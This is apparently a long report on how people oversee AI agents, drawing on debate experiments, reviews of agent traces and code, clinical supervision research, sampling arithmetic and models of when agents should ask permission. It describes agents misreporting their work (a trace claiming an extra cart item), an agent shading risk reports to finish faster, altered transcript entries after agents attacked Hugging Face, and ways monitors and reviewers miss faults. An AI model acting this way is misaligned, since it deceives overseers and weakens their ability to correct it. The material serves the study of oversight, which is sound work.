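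These figures do not show how often questioning an ordinary AI agent would work. Consultancy is a deliberately harsh test because it assigns the consultant to defend a wrong answer half of the time, which real agents are not assigned to do. The 2023 comparison was also loosely controlled, since Michael and colleagues added consultancy only after several months of collecting debates.

### Debate when nothing is hidden

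The story experiments create a context gap. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) studied something closer to a capability gap. Its questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft, and no text was hidden from the judges. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments, and the judges were either members of the public or AI models that generally score lower on benchmarks.

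Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again. The researchers recruited people so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The AI judges in this table received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
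| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

The changes were statistically significant only for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51% to 49%, but they became more confident. An overseer may likewise come away from a long exchange with an agent surer of a wrong decision.

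Most of the AI judges were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate, although the paper's title could suggest the opposite. They were more accurate because they already knew many of the answers, so people had more to learn. Even after a debate, people were right only 58% of the time on questions where guessing would have given 50%. The debate group started about ten percentage points below the consultancy group and ended about nine points above it. With roughly 100 people in each group, chance could easily account for a final difference of that size, so the improvement within the debate group is better evidence than the comparison between groups.

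Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when judges have to give up a belief. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debates. They also report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which fits their suggestion. None of the AI judges is among the strongest models now available, so the results may not apply to those.

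### An agent says that a change is safe

Suppose an AI agent has rewritten the part of a company's billing program that calculates when each invoice is due. The agent reports that the change is safe. The overseer has not read the code and has ten minutes for questions.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, offer a useful test for choosing questions. An answer counts as evidence only if it leads to a check that has a known chance of exposing a false claim no matter what the AI says. Answers to other questions may help the overseer decide what to check, but they should not make her more willing to accept the claim, however plausible they sound.

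| Question | What the overseer can do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Are you sure the change is safe? | Nothing. The agent could say yes in either case. |
| Why did you write it this way? | Very little, though the answer may suggest something to check. |
| Which parts of the program use these due dates? | Search the code herself and compare the results with the agent's list. |
| Which tests cover the change, and what were the results? | Run the tests again. |
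| What would go wrong if the change were unsafe? | Try that case, such as an invoice dated 29 February, in the old and new versions. |
| What did you not check? | Check whatever the agent names. If it names nothing, she has learned little. |
| How would we undo the change? | Follow the steps on a copy of the program. |

The questions about what would go wrong and how to undo the change correspond to the last two steps of a case review, "evidence against" and "next step". The questions are useful because the agent has to commit to a specific answer that could turn out to be false.

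Who chooses the checks also matters. Suppose the search finds 100 places that use the due dates, and the overseer has time to test 20. If the agent chooses them, it may pick the ones it has already tested. If she chooses at random and ten of the 100 are broken, she has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one is broken, her chance is 20%. Random checks can therefore reveal widespread faults but will usually miss a single serious one, so she needs some idea of where to look for it.

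More checks also give the overseer more chances to make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' procedure rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. If the overseer wrongly fails a sound result 2% of the time, she will reject a safe change in about a third of reviews with 20 checks (1 − 0.98²⁰), unless she repeats each failed check before deciding. Their work is mathematical and involved no human participants, so the error rates of real overseers remain to be measured.

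### Facts the overseer doesn't know to ask about

Suppose the accounting department has separate software, which the overseer has never heard of, that reads the due dates every night and expects them in the old format. The agent answers all seven questions truthfully and the tests pass, but the change still breaks the accounts. When the overseer asked which parts of the program used the due dates, the agent gave a complete list, which did not include the accounting software because it is not part of the program.

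She would have found the problem by asking whether anything outside the program depended on the dates. An experienced engineer might have thought to ask this, just as the supervisor thought to ask whether the child had choked. An overseer without that experience could keep a list of questions based on earlier failures and ask them every time, though the list would help less with new kinds of problems.

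Judges in the story experiments had an advantage over the overseer because one of their two options was always the right answer, so they knew what kind of evidence would decide the matter. Even so, they often failed to get that evidence from an adviser who was withholding it. The overseer knows that the change may be unsafe, but nobody has given her the specific possibility that the accounting program will stop working, which she could then ask about.

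A second agent could supply that sentence if the overseer gave it the same files and assigned it to argue that the change is unsafe. If the files contain a note about the accounting program, the second agent has a reason to quote it, even if the first agent overlooked it or left it out. This is an inference from the debate experiments, which did not involve software changes. An agent assigned to find danger will also argue for it when there is none, so the overseer should ask it for a quotation or a case where the change fails. If the files never mention the accounting program, the two agents may not discover it, and someone would have to ask the accounting department.

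## Does the full record let an overseer find the errors?

A full record can reveal errors that a report leaves out, but people who check the record still miss many of them. In an October 2026 experiment, programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects in an AI agent's code, and they were confident about most of the ones they left in. Clinical supervisors have a more basic problem, because they rarely see or hear the sessions.

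### How often supervisors hear the work

In the Washington recordings described earlier, supervisors reviewed some of the clinician's actual practice in only 5% of meetings, in large part because they had little time. The average meeting lasted 26 minutes, and listening to one 50-minute session would have taken nearly twice that. *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment* adds that clinicians find regular adherence checks too onerous on top of their other work, and that ratings by an expert or a colleague can cost more than a service can afford.

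Even studies that set out to record sessions lose some of them. In *Brief Motivational Workplace Intervention to Reduce Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Consumption*, a study of counselling for health care workers, 247 sessions were eligible for recording but raters had only 199. If awkward sessions are more likely to go unrecorded, the remaining ones will make the counsellors look better than they are.

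Ratings of a session also depend on who makes them. *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment* compared four kinds of rater on sessions by eight Ontario therapists who treated young people with eating disorders. On 13 items from the first three sessions, a colleague who had basic training in the treatment and worked from recordings reached at least fair agreement with an expert on seven. Parents did so on four, and the therapists themselves, who had been in the room, on two. But the colleague was also much harsher than the expert, giving the first session an average of 3.65 out of 7 where the expert gave 5.00. There was only one such colleague, so another might have been more lenient.

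Supervision that includes observation can improve clinicians' skills. In a study of counsellors learning motivational interviewing, those assigned to live supervision scored better on a skills questionnaire than those who had only attended a workshop (Smith, Bertone and colleagues, 2018). But only the first group received supervision, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of being observed. The questionnaire was also only a modestly accurate measure of skill, and the result doesn't show whether the supervisors found errors they would otherwise have missed.

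### Judging a session from nine minutes

A supervisor may not need to hear a whole session to judge a clinician's general skill. *Rating motivational interviewing fidelity from thin slices* (2018) examined how much of a session a rater needs to hear. According to *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment*, rating about nine minutes, or a third of a session, was nearly as reliable as rating the whole session. A supervisor could therefore sample three sessions in the time it takes to hear one.

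Short samples work for this purpose because the scores describe habits. Under the standard scoring system for motivational interviewing, a rater listens to 20 minutes of a session, gives four overall ratings for qualities such as empathy, and counts ten kinds of behaviour, including questions and reflections, in which the counsellor puts the client's meaning into words. A counsellor who asks a string of questions without reflecting the answers back probably does so throughout the session, so almost any excerpt will show it.

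But an excerpt can easily miss a rare event. Suppose a counsellor should ask about suicidal thoughts and does so once, briefly, in a 27-minute session. A random nine-minute excerpt has only about a one in three chance of including the question. A supervisor who doesn't hear it can't tell whether the counsellor forgot to ask or asked at another point.

Raters sometimes choose the excerpt more carefully. In *Disseminating skills to carers of people with eating disorders*, they heard a random 20 minutes of each selected session, excluding the session's first and last five minutes to make the excerpt more informative. This leaves out greetings and appointments, but it would also miss a client who mentions something alarming while leaving.

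An overseer who reads part of an AI agent's log will probably face the same limits, though this is an inference from research on counselling. A random sample of 20 actions might show whether the agent tends to read files before editing them. But the agent can delete a folder with a single command. The median session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data has 59 actions, and a random 20 of those would include that command only about a third of the time.

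### Software that scores every session

Software can transcribe a recorded session, label what the counsellor says, and calculate scores like those of a human rater. It can do this for every recording, which no supervisor has time to do. Software is well suited to counting questions and reflections, but giving an overall rating of empathy is harder because it depends on judgement.

Developers usually train and test such software against human ratings, which are uncertain. *Should We Trust our Judgments about the Proficiency of Motivational Interviewing Counselors* (Dunn, Darnell and colleagues, 2014) reports that agreement between raters has varied widely between studies. If the raters who supplied the training data were harsh, like the colleague in Ontario, the software may score harshly too, and its consistency could make its scores look more trustworthy than they are.

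The scores also cover only what the scoring system measures. A counsellor could earn excellent marks for reflections and never ask a client about suicidal thoughts. Automated scores may therefore help a supervisor most in choosing which recordings to hear, provided she also listens to some with good scores.

### Three items in the record, two in the cart

Overseers of AI agents usually have a record, so the main question is whether they can use it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent works in a web browser. Its display, called a trace, combines screenshots with the agent's own descriptions and summaries of its steps, so unlike a log, it is partly self-report.

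In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once, one of which was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and the trace listed three items as added. The participant read this and believed it, although the cart in the browser visibly held only two.

The other tasks went worse. Five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes produced a wrong result, as did ten of twelve attempts to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

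The second study tested three shorter displays of a GPT-4o agent's finished work. Participants decided whether each of the agent's answers was correct.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written summary linked to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
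| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different questions, which may account for some of the differences. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". The flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, but an agent with a sensible plan can still read the wrong number off a web page.

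The list of assumptions addressed a different problem. The agent had to make choices about details nobody had specified, such as whether to assume that the family lived in Washington State and qualified for cheaper tickets. A trace of its actions may not show that there was a choice.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

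The table gives the effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large.

| | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
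| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when participants missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The study was small, so all three effects are uncertain. The interval for time includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display did not help them find more errors. Its four-percentage-point gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people using the ordinary display had rejected. With the new display, participants were also more confident when they missed an error (4.82) than when they found one (4.23).

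The design of the new display may explain some of this misplaced confidence. The display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had met by its own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a check mark. An overseer could avoid this by having software base the marks on independent evidence, such as the contents of the shopping cart. The study did not test that change.

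Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday life, so people may find even fewer errors outside a study.

### Code that passes its tests

In shopping and travel tasks, an overseer can often look up the right answer. Code is harder to judge. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the provided tests in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the tests but broke a requirement. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. They had also chosen the defects, so the results describe how people check code, not how often a particular model makes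 mistakes.

One silent defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds when totaling a customer's charges. Running the example supplied with the task might not expose the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases with a usable result.

| What the participant did | Cases |
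|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 unsuccessful cases, the participant went no further than the required tests or a general check. Most participants did something extra, so telling them to check the work would probably have made little difference. They needed to think of a specific way the code could be wrong. Overseers had the same difficulty when they questioned an agent about facts they had no reason to suspect.

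Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. Seeing their results halfway through the session did not make their confidence more accurate, although they fixed more defects afterwards (51%, up from 28%). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Participants who fixed one defect and missed another generally gave the one they fixed a higher thoroughness rating.

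Participants also spent longer on the tasks in which they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the others. Some of that time must have gone on the repair. Participants who succeeded spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could mistake its most careful reviewers for idle ones.

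Skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. All participants could read all of the code, so the context gap was small. Many lacked the skill to see what was wrong with the code, and a more complete record would not have given them that skill.

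### How developers check agents at work

Experienced developers seem to read even less of the record in their ordinary work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025, 12 from a single company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because they split their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly.

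When the developers reviewed finished work, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with unfamiliar tools or languages.

Each shortcut saves time, but other studies show where the first two fail. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often depart from their plans, and silent defects pass the tests by definition. The fourth shortcut is the most worrying because it leads developers to check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that "they looked legit".

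Developers differed in how closely they checked agents' work. One approved every line of code that was going into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on his understanding of it. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Checking more carefully when mistakes would do more harm is reasonable, but it is hard to sustain. Developers explained that an agent asked to fix one problem might change other parts of the code, so they had to review everything again.

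### Losing vigilance

Checking gets harder when the agent is usually right. If 2% of cases are faulty, a reviewer will see an average of 49 sound ones before each faulty one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reliable automation makes people complacent and gives them fewer chances to practise the skills they need to catch its mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the better a system works, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

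Mitchell and colleagues base this argument largely on research into other kinds of automation and early studies of generative AI. *Looks Fine to Me* offers a little direct evidence about agents. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. A single success may have been enough to make them relax, but only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect needs a larger study before anyone uses it to design work schedules.

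### How many cases to review

An overseer with hundreds of cases can read only some of them. If she chooses at random, her chance of finding at least one faulty case is

chance = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

where p is the share of cases that are faulty, d is the chance that she notices the fault when she reviews a faulty case, and n is the number of cases she reviews. The formula assumes that she draws from a large number of cases and that each review is independent of the others.

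Suppose 2% of cases are faulty and the overseer notices every fault in the cases she reviews. Reviewing 50 cases gives her a 64% chance of finding at least one fault (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). For a 95% chance, she needs to review 149. If she notices only half of the faults in the cases she reviews, she needs 299. If she notices 39%, the

share of silent defects that participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed, she needs about 380.

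These figures are for finding one faulty case, which is much easier than finding them all. If she reviews 149 of 1,000 cases, she will come across only about three of the 20 faulty ones. A clean result is also weaker evidence than it seems. If nearly 6% of cases are faulty, a sample of 50 will contain no faulty cases about one time in twenty, so even a reviewer who never misses a fault could find nothing.

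Clinical research projects often check fewer sessions than this. *Is the process of delivery of an individually tailored lifestyle intervention* describes a trial of lifestyle advice for people with inherited high cholesterol, in which experts scored 20 randomly chosen recordings, about 10% of all sessions. That may be enough to judge the coaches' usual style, which was the purpose. But if 2% of the sessions had contained a serious mistake, the experts would have had about a one in three chance of hearing any of them.

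Reading more cases doesn't help with faults the reviewer can't recognise. The formula uses an average value for d, as if every fault were equally easy to notice, but in *Looks Fine to Me* the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. An overseer could read hundreds of logs, find all the easy faults, and wrongly conclude there were no others.

### Choosing which cases to review

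An overseer can improve her chances of finding a fault by reviewing the cases most likely to contain one. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 tasks, 20 of them with a serious fault. Software flags the 100 logs that contain a failed command, a deleted file or a departure from the plan, and these include 12 of the 20 faults. Because 12% of the flagged logs contain a serious fault, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one by reviewing 24 of them, assuming she notices every fault. If she sampled at random from all 1,000 tasks, she would have to review 149 for the same chance.

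The other eight faults are among the 900 logs the software did not flag. She will never find them if she reads only flagged logs. They could also be the most harmful, since a silent defect may leave no failed command in the log. If she also read 50 random unflagged logs, she would have slightly more than a one in three chance of finding at least one of the eight. Finding one would also teach her something about what the flags miss.

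These numbers are invented to show the trade-off. A real overseer wouldn't know how many faults her flags had missed unless she sampled the unflagged cases too.

### When software reads the record

Some records are so large that people cannot read even a useful sample. Outside reviewers faced this problem after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established the main sequence of events from about 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files, but the reviewers had to rely heavily on error-prone AI analysts, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained altered entries. The records also gave no protection during the attack, because OpenAI did not know it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how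 its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Simpler automated checks can also fail unnoticed. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman without formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The agents used Anthropic's Claude models, whose versions the study does not give. She could not review the code, so she depended on tests, monitoring software and separate reviewing agents.

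Several of those checks gave false reassurance. Some monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. The pass rate in one report included only the checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks failed to run and 88 of the other 90 passed, the report would show a pass rate of 98%, although only 88% of all the checks had passed.

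She responded by testing the checks, recreating known failures and making sure that the relevant check caught them. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four outside lists of security risks and requirements, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. This is a single case, and it can't show whether her methods reduced the number of faults. Recreating failures also tests only for known problems.

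An overseer could test human reviewers in the same way, by adding a few cases with known faults to their queue. She could use the share they caught as a realistic value for d in the sampling formula, and an occasional fault might keep reviewers more alert. Both benefits are inferences from the studies above. Some of the planted faults would have to pass every test, or the reviewers would seem better at finding errors than they are.

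## When should an agent ask before acting?

An AI agent should ask before acting if it has found a danger that the overseer cannot see, or if it needs to know what she wants. But a request protects her only if she reads it carefully, and people who receive many requests tend to approve them. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. In a test published in August 2026, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers stopped a clearly dangerous command.

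### How hospital supervisors watch over trainees

A senior doctor in a teaching hospital is responsible for many patients whom trainees examine and treat. Researchers who spent 216 hours observing teaching teams in Canadian hospitals described several ways in which supervisors protect these patients:

- **Routine oversight** is checking that the supervisor plans in advance, such as hearing about every new patient each morning.
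- **Responsive oversight** is a closer check after something has raised a concern. If a trainee reports a mild chest infection but the patient's oxygen level is very low, the supervisor may examine the patient herself.
- **Backstage oversight** happens without the trainee's direct knowledge. The supervisor might look up a patient's test results on her own.
- **Direct patient care** goes beyond oversight. The supervisor takes over because the case exceeds the trainee's competence.

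An overseer of an AI agent could likewise read every final report, open the log when a report looks odd, run her own checks without telling the agent, and finish a difficult task herself. But in each case she has to decide to step in, and she may do so too late if only the agent has seen the problem, a situation in which a trainee has to ask for help.

### Why trainees hesitate to ask

In *Preserving Professional Credibility* (2009), Tara Kennedy and colleagues studied how trainees decide when to ask before acting. They observed and interviewed members of teaching teams at three Canadian hospitals, then held 36 longer interviews, using video scenes to bring out influences that people might not mention unprompted.

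When deciding whether to ask a supervisor, trainees considered how important the question was, whether the matter fell within their role, and whether the supervisor was available and approachable. They also considered their own skill, their desire for independence, and how asking might affect their evaluation. They believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility.

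To protect their credibility, trainees explained why their requests were important, waited for a good moment, made a plan before asking, and chose whom to ask. Making a plan first helps the supervisor, because a question like "I think she needs a scan, do you agree?" gives the supervisor a proposal to challenge. But a patient may have to wait while the trainee looks for a good moment, and a trainee who picks the most approachable colleague may bypass the one responsible for the case. Interviews with trainees can explain why they hesitate to ask, but can't show how often that hesitation harms patients.

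Trainees seek support more readily when supervisors are approachable and have made clear when to call, according to *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on doctors' training. Supervisors who complain about earlier calls discourage new ones, though perhaps only when the trainee is unsure whether a call is justified. A trainee who hesitates over a doubtful case still has time to prevent the harm, unlike one who hides a mistake afterwards.

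An AI agent has no professional reputation to protect, but it could also come to ask too rarely if training rewards it for finishing tasks and penalises it for interrupting people. This is an inference that the hospital studies cannot test.

### Permission for one task at a time

Medical educators call the decision to let a trainee do something with less supervision "entrustment." In *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), Olle ten Cate recommends making this decision separately for each activity, such as taking spinal fluid from a child or leading a meeting with a patient's family. General marks for knowledge or communication often don't show whether a trainee is ready to do a particular job alone.

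The decision uses five levels of supervision, which *Entrustment in physician-patient communication* sets out in full. The table's last column is an inference about how they might apply to an AI agent that maintains a customer database.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Possible equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe | Read the database and suggest changes |
| 2 | Act with the supervisor in the room | Make each change only after the overseer approves it |
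| 3 | Act with the supervisor available at a distance and reviewing the findings | Make changes that the overseer reviews afterwards |
| 4 | Act unsupervised | Make changes without routine review |
| 5 | Supervise junior trainees | Direct other agents that make changes |

The same agent could be at level 4 for correcting spelling in addresses and level 2 for deleting accounts.

How closely to supervise a trainee depends on the stakes as well as the trainee's ability. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making* gives the example of a medical student about to interview a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor could sit in, or wait for the student's presentation and judge the interview from that. The supervisor might choose differently for a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain, because he could die if the student, though no less able,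 misses a symptom.

Supervisors also consider character. *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) drew five themes from 13 publications on what supervisors look for, including skill, truthfulness, and recognising one's limits and asking for help. A 2008 study by Kennedy also found that trust depended partly on truthfulness and "discernment of limitations", according to ICE Blog's *Helping Students Grapple with Mixed Messages*.

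A supervisor who leaves the room relies on the trainee to call her back, so a skilled trainee who never admits to being unsure may be riskier to leave alone than a weaker one who asks. Similarly, before giving an AI agent more freedom, an overseer needs to know whether it reports its failures and stops when a task is beyond its ability, as well as whether it does most tasks well. She should check again when the developer replaces the model.

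### The robot and the damaged shelf

An agent can fail to ask even when it is honest, knows about the danger and shares its overseer's goal. Tong illustrates this with an imaginary warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that a bracket holding the shelf has partly collapsed. The operator, who can't see this from the floor, puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%.

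The robot can go ahead with its plan or ask the operator to review it first. If it asks, she can trust the plan or stop it; otherwise, she can't stop it. The table shows how likely each outcome is and how much she values it.

| Outcome | Value | Chance if the shelf is sound | Chance if the bracket is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster retrieval, no incident | +500 | 80% | 0% |
| Faster retrieval, slight misalignment | +200 | 15% | 0% |
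| Normal retrieval | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Dropped item | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Toppled stack | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| **Average value of the plan** | | **+430** | **−840** |

The operator doesn't know which kind of shelf this is, so she values the plan at

0.70 × 430 + 0.30 × (−840) = +49

Stopping the plan is worth 0, so she would stop it only if she put the risk above about 34% (430 ÷ 1,270). Her estimate is 30%, so she trusts it. Suppose she regards requests for review as a formality. A request then won't change her estimate, and she will approve the plan anyway. Each request also lowers the result by 100, for example through lost time. The robot therefore gains nothing by asking, so it goes ahead, and the average result is −840.

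Now suppose that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, and the operator knows this. She can then infer from a request that the shelf is unsafe, so she stops the plan and they lose 100 instead of 840.

The gain is smaller on average because the robot doesn't know the operator's priorities. In the model, there is a 50% chance that she would want to stop an unsafe retrieval. Otherwise she would let it go ahead, and the request would be wasted. Asking about a hazard therefore avoids an average loss of 420 (0.5 × 840) at a cost of 100. Hazards occur 30% of the time, so the average gain across all retrievals is

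0.30 × (420 − 100) = 96

By the same figures, the robot should ask about a hazard if the chance that the operator would want to stop is more than about 12% (100 ÷ 840). It doesn't matter how rare hazards are, because she learns from the request that this is one of them.

Needless requests can wipe out the gain. Suppose the robot also asked about half of the retrievals from sound shelves. The chance of a hazard when the robot asked would then be 46% (0.30 ÷ 0.65), still high enough for a cautious operator to stop the plan. But she would also stop many safe retrievals, and the extra requests would themselves reduce the payoff. With Tong's payoffs, the average gain of 96 would become a loss of about 14 (96 − 0.35 × (0.5 × 430 + 100)).

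If the robot keeps working on the same faulty rack, the operator can learn about the danger in two ways. She might see an accident, which happens in 90% of retrievals when the bracket is failing and never when the shelf is sound. Or the robot might ask for approval even though she still treats requests as a formality. In Tong's version, she approves the first plan, realises afterwards what the request meant, and stops the next one. She realises this too late for the first retrieval, so it would be better to agree on what a request means before the work starts.

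Tong's robot is certain about the hazard, but a real agent may misjudge a hazard or miss it. An agreement about what requests mean can't help with a hazard the agent has missed.

### When the agent and the overseer want different things

Tong's operator has no reason to suspect the robot of misleading her, because they have the same payoffs. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what happens when interests differ. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends her a message that she cannot check and that does not itself affect either one's payoff. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The further apart their interests are, the less she can learn from a message she has reason to believe.

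Suppose an agent knows how risky a change is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The overseer wants to spend one minute on checks for each point of risk. The agent's training rewarded it for finishing quickly, so it does best if she spends ten minutes less than that. If she took exact numbers at face value, the agent would report a risk of 50 as 40. She would come to expect this and stop believing the numbers.

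A cruder message can still work. Suppose the agent reports "low" for risks below 70 and "high" for risks above it. The overseer spends 35 minutes on a low-risk change, which is the average of 0 and 70, and 85 minutes on a high-risk one. An agent with a risk of exactly 70 would prefer 60 minutes, which is equally far from both. It does better by reporting "low" when the risk is below 70 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. If the agent preferred 25 minutes less than the overseer, she could learn nothing from any message it sent. These figures assume that, for both of them, the loss from checking too much or too little rises with the square of the error.

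Applying this to AI agents is an inference, since an agent may not choose its messages as strategically as the sender in the model. The limit applies only to claims that the overseer can't check. If a request points to a particular line in the log, she can look it up whatever the agent's interests are. Crawford and Sobel's work and Tong's both assume that the agent can put what it knows into a message. Research on eliciting latent knowledge has not yet shown how to guarantee this.

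### When developers want agents to check in

Developers want agents to ask mainly when a mistake would be serious or the task is unclear. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. It found that 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing code that was critical, in live use or important for security, and 57% wanted it to ask when their instructions were unclear. Asking before a critical change gives the developer a chance to prevent harm, and asking about unclear instructions gets the agent information that only the developer has.

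These preferences seem to reflect past trouble with agents. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to ask about ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Among those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. The sample wasn't representative of developers, and Wu and colleagues discarded well over half of the submissions, many because people had answered implausibly fast.

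Few developers want constant questions. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) asked 21 programmers, most of them very experienced, when they wanted an agent to check in. Eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

The timing of check-ins matters as much as their number. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a check-in is too late if the agent has already made the payment or sent the message. They examined 63 research papers and other public documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed the use of tools, but only six clearly showed the points at which a person could intervene. Some systems may have check-ins that their documents don't describe, but an outsider often can't tell whether an agent will stop before a step it can't undo.

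### How often agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best evidence from everyday use. It analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, a period that included several model releases. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

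Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 stops:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

In most of these stops, the agent asked for information or a decision. Few resembled the warehouse robot's warning, although an agent could also mention a danger while offering a choice.

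Claude Code asks more often on harder tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect how often it asks. A better test would count the times an agent should have asked but didn't.

Shukla and colleagues ran a very small test of this kind. Their agent, Hedwig, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and adjusts how often it asks based on which actions a developer has approved or refused. They compared it with Claude Code, which received the same preferences as written rules. Both agents did two programming tasks for a simulated cautious developer. Claude Opus 4.7 judged that four of the 11 file changes required a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code asked about only two, even though its rules covered the ones it missed. For a simulated developer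 who wanted few interruptions, Claude Code correctly asked nothing, while Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions.

### How often people simply approve

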